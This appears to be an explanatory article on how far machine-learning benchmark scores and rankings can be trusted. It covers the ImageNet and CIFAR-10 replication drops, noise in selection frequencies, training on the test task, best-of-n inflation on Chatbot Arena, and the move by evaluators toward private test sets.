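For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same years as the originals. Online workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the team could measure selection frequencies for those as well. The team then chose 10,000 new pictures, ten per class, with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals.

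| Test and model | Original test | New test | Drop | Rank on original and new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1, 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16, 14 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31, 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4, 1 |
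| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65, 65 |

With five guesses per picture, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% on the original ImageNet test to 90% on the re-run, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. But the rankings hardly changed, and the models that swapped places at the top had been within half a point of each other.

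### Why tuning to the old test is an unlikely cause

Let $A$ be a model's accuracy on a test set and $P$ its accuracy on the whole population of pictures from which that set was drawn. The drop then has three parts:

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}}) + (P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}}) + (P_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}})$$

The drop in scores has three parts. The first is overfitting to the particular pictures in the old test, the second is a difference between the two populations of pictures, and the third is chance, which accounts for at most about a point with 10,000 pictures.

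Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models to see whether scores fell because of overfitting or because the pictures had changed. Each point that models gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Overfitting should have made the gain on the new test smaller than one point, because newer models built on more rounds of tuning against the old test, which would have inflated their scores on it more.

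These figures flatter the newer models a little, because a model close to 100% has few points left to lose. A simple model from the same paper allows for this. It gives each picture a difficulty and each classifier a skill, both on the scale of a bell curve. If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}}) - d$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve and $d$ reflects the added difficulty. For the CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main table, $d$ is always between 0.42 and 0.48, so about the same increase in difficulty cost the best model 3 points and the worst 12.5. For the ImageNet models, $d$ is between 0.31 and 0.36. It is slightly larger for the newest models than for AlexNet, which leaves room for a point or two of extra overfitting but not for 11.

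Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't detect overfitting that affects all models equally. Rebuilding a little-used image test in the same way, as a control like the one in VeRA, might have revealed it.

### How noise made the new pictures harder

The choice of pictures had a large effect on the scores. Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool and checked the labels in each.

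| Pictures chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of selection frequencies as the originals | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

The first row is the main puzzle. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 71%, so the new ones should have been about as easy.

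*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found the likely reason the scores fell. Only about ten workers had rated each picture, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. Suppose an original picture and a Flickr candidate both have a measured frequency of 75%. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out unclear pictures, while the Flickr pool still contained many, so the candidate is more likely to be an unclear picture that happened to get a high rating. Matching pictures by measured frequency therefore tends to produce a harder test.

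In an illustrative model by Engstrom and colleagues, the new set is a mixture of pictures like the originals and pictures like the unfiltered pool. With $n$ workers per picture, the unfiltered share is

$$\frac{\alpha + \beta}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. If both are 2 and ten workers rate each picture, the share is 4/14, or 29%. It shrinks as more workers rate each picture but never reaches zero.

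Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers rate each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new pictures were harder to recognise. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The bias is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, though here it affected the people building the test rather than the developers of the models.

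The correction covers only ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues had people label the pictures that were hardest for the models. People's average accuracy was not significantly lower on the new pictures than on the original ones, so some of the models' drop on CIFAR-10 may reflect weaknesses specific to the models.

### When accuracy lies on a line

The pattern in the re-run also appears when the test pictures differ more from the training pictures. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained many kinds of image model and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. On the bell-curve scale, the points often lay close to a straight line. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data usually moved it along that line.

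One test used models trained on satellite pictures from 2002 to 2013. The shifted score was their accuracy on pictures from 2016 to 2018 in whichever region of the world they did worst. The line relating ordinary scores to shifted scores still accounted for 98% of the variation between 162 models. A developer who raised the ordinary score could therefore expect accuracy in the worst region to improve too.

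In other cases, the ordinary score was a poor guide. One task was to detect tumours in tissue samples. Models that scored 95% on samples from hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and this apparently affected some models much more than others. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the relationship between ordinary scores and scores on the changed data. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the line relating the two scores was different for models already trained on ImageNet than for models trained from scratch.

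Waterbirds is another exception, since networks with almost the same average accuracy had very different accuracy on their worst group. An ordinary score is therefore a reasonable guide to performance on rarer cases only if someone has checked that the two rise together for those models and cases.

### Hardt's argument for rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains why benchmarks were useful despite their faults. He reviews the usual complaints, including gaming, overfitting and misleading comparisons between people and machines. In statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but researchers put them on the internet and competed on them for years. Benchmarks still drove progress, and Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's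 *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

According to daily.dev's summary of the book's preface, Hardt treats the ranking of models, not their absolute scores, as the real scientific result. The ImageNet re-run illustrates why, since harder pictures tend to lower every model's score and can therefore leave the ranking unchanged.

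The order of models often matters more for research than their exact scores. In 2012, AlexNet's large lead on ImageNet persuaded many researchers to take up deep neural networks. AlexNet's score fell by 12.5 points on the new pictures, but it still beat Fisher vectors, an older method, by 20 points. The size of that lead is uncertain because the team's version of Fisher vectors was weaker than the published one, but neural networks were still better.

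A buyer can't tell from a ranking whether even the best model is good enough. A company that can tolerate one error in five needs to know whether a model that scores 83% will be only 72% accurate in practice. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use.

### Training on the test task

The order held on ImageNet partly because most of the models had learned from the same training pictures. Developers of language models choose their own data, and some may include far more practice for a popular test than others do. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task". Unlike contamination, it doesn't require the model to see any test items. Nvidia's practice prompts built from IFEval's templates are an example.

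Such practice can change the order of models, as it did when Goldstein and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on different constraints.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Suppose model A has already been trained on multiple-choice science questions and scores 70%, while model B has not and scores 62%. An evaluator trains both on the same few thousand questions, and A rises to 72% and B to 76%. B originally scored lower because it lacked this training, and it is the better model to build on.

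When the researchers did this with real models, much of the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones trained with similar compute disappeared. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, a later study by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, reports that different benchmarks agree more about which models are better once all the models have had the same practice.

The method measures what a model could do after training, but most users get the model as it is, so for them A really is better at these questions. An evaluator also needs permission to train each model, so the method is hard to apply to many closed ones.

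### Chatbot Arena and the best of n

The strongest evidence that a ranking itself can be distorted comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million Arena contests between models and found that the Arena allowed this only for some companies, including Meta, which tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this.

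As in the earlier example of twenty equally accurate versions, publishing the best score inflates it even if the versions are identical. To estimate by how much on the Arena, let each version's score be its true skill $s$ plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected best score is

$$E[\text{best of } n] = s + m_n \sigma$$

where $m_n$ grows with the number of versions. In one test by Singh and colleagues, a score of 1,052 had a margin of error of about 21.5 points, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 11.

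| Identical versions tested | $m_n$ | Expected inflation in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

If the versions differ in skill, the best score will be higher still, but part of the gain will be real. For example, if true skill varies by as much as the random error, the best of ten versions will score about 24 points above average, and half of that lead will disappear in a new round of voting.

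Singh and colleagues also tried this on the Arena by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. A 17-point difference is ordinary with errors of this size, and a company that published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

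The simulations in the paper are less convincing. It reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Random errors of 11 points can't produce either figure, so the simulated versions must have differed in skill or received fewer votes.

The same kind of luck could have had little effect on ImageNet. PNASNet's original score had a margin of error of about 0.35 points, so even among 1,000 equally good models, we would expect the top score to be only about 0.6 points too high. Selecting the best version distorts a ranking when the errors are large compared with the differences between models, as they were among close competitors on the Arena.

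Frequent testing also gives companies more of the Arena's questions to train on. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks.

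The Arena's organisers publicly rejected the charge of unfairness. They said that all developers were welcome to submit models, that one company's choice to submit more did not mean the Arena treated others unfairly, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. Equal access would make the contest fairer, but scores would still be inflated, most of all for whoever submitted the most versions. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and to limit private versions, for example to three per company. The Arena could also discard the votes used to choose a version and score that version on new ones.

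### More private tests

Evaluators have responded partly by keeping more of their questions or answers secret. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of private test sets in its Intelligence Index from 20% to 40%, mainly to make it harder for companies to game the results. It raised the weight to 45% later that month and to 60% in version 5 of the index, released on October 27. That 60% comes from five of the nine tests, which cover office projects, business software, coding, physics and factual knowledge.

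With the new version, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model (one that developers release or plan to release for download) grew from 3 points to 12. The new index has harder tests as well as private ones, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that models were trained for the public tests. The gap was widest on two of the public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model in that comparison, ranked first on another public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

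Secrecy makes it much harder to train on the exact questions, but it doesn't prevent every kind of practice. Evaluators usually reach closed models through the developer's servers, so the developer receives the questions the first time its model takes the test. It may promise not to use them, but outsiders can't easily check. Evaluators also publish sample questions, which a developer can imitate. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test in the index, has private tasks, but they come from open-source projects that models may have been trained on, as with the Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

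Private tests are also harder for outsiders to audit. OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro because they could read them. With a private test, users have to trust the owner to find such faults.

Secrecy also doesn't help an evaluator decide what to test. Nathan Lambert, first author of the Tülu 3 paper, argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that AI companies know much more about raising scores than evaluators know about creating meaningful tests for the best models. AA-Briefcase, the private test of office work, makes up 15% of the index and has 91 tasks from four projects, so a model could be poor at many other kinds of office work without getting a lower score.
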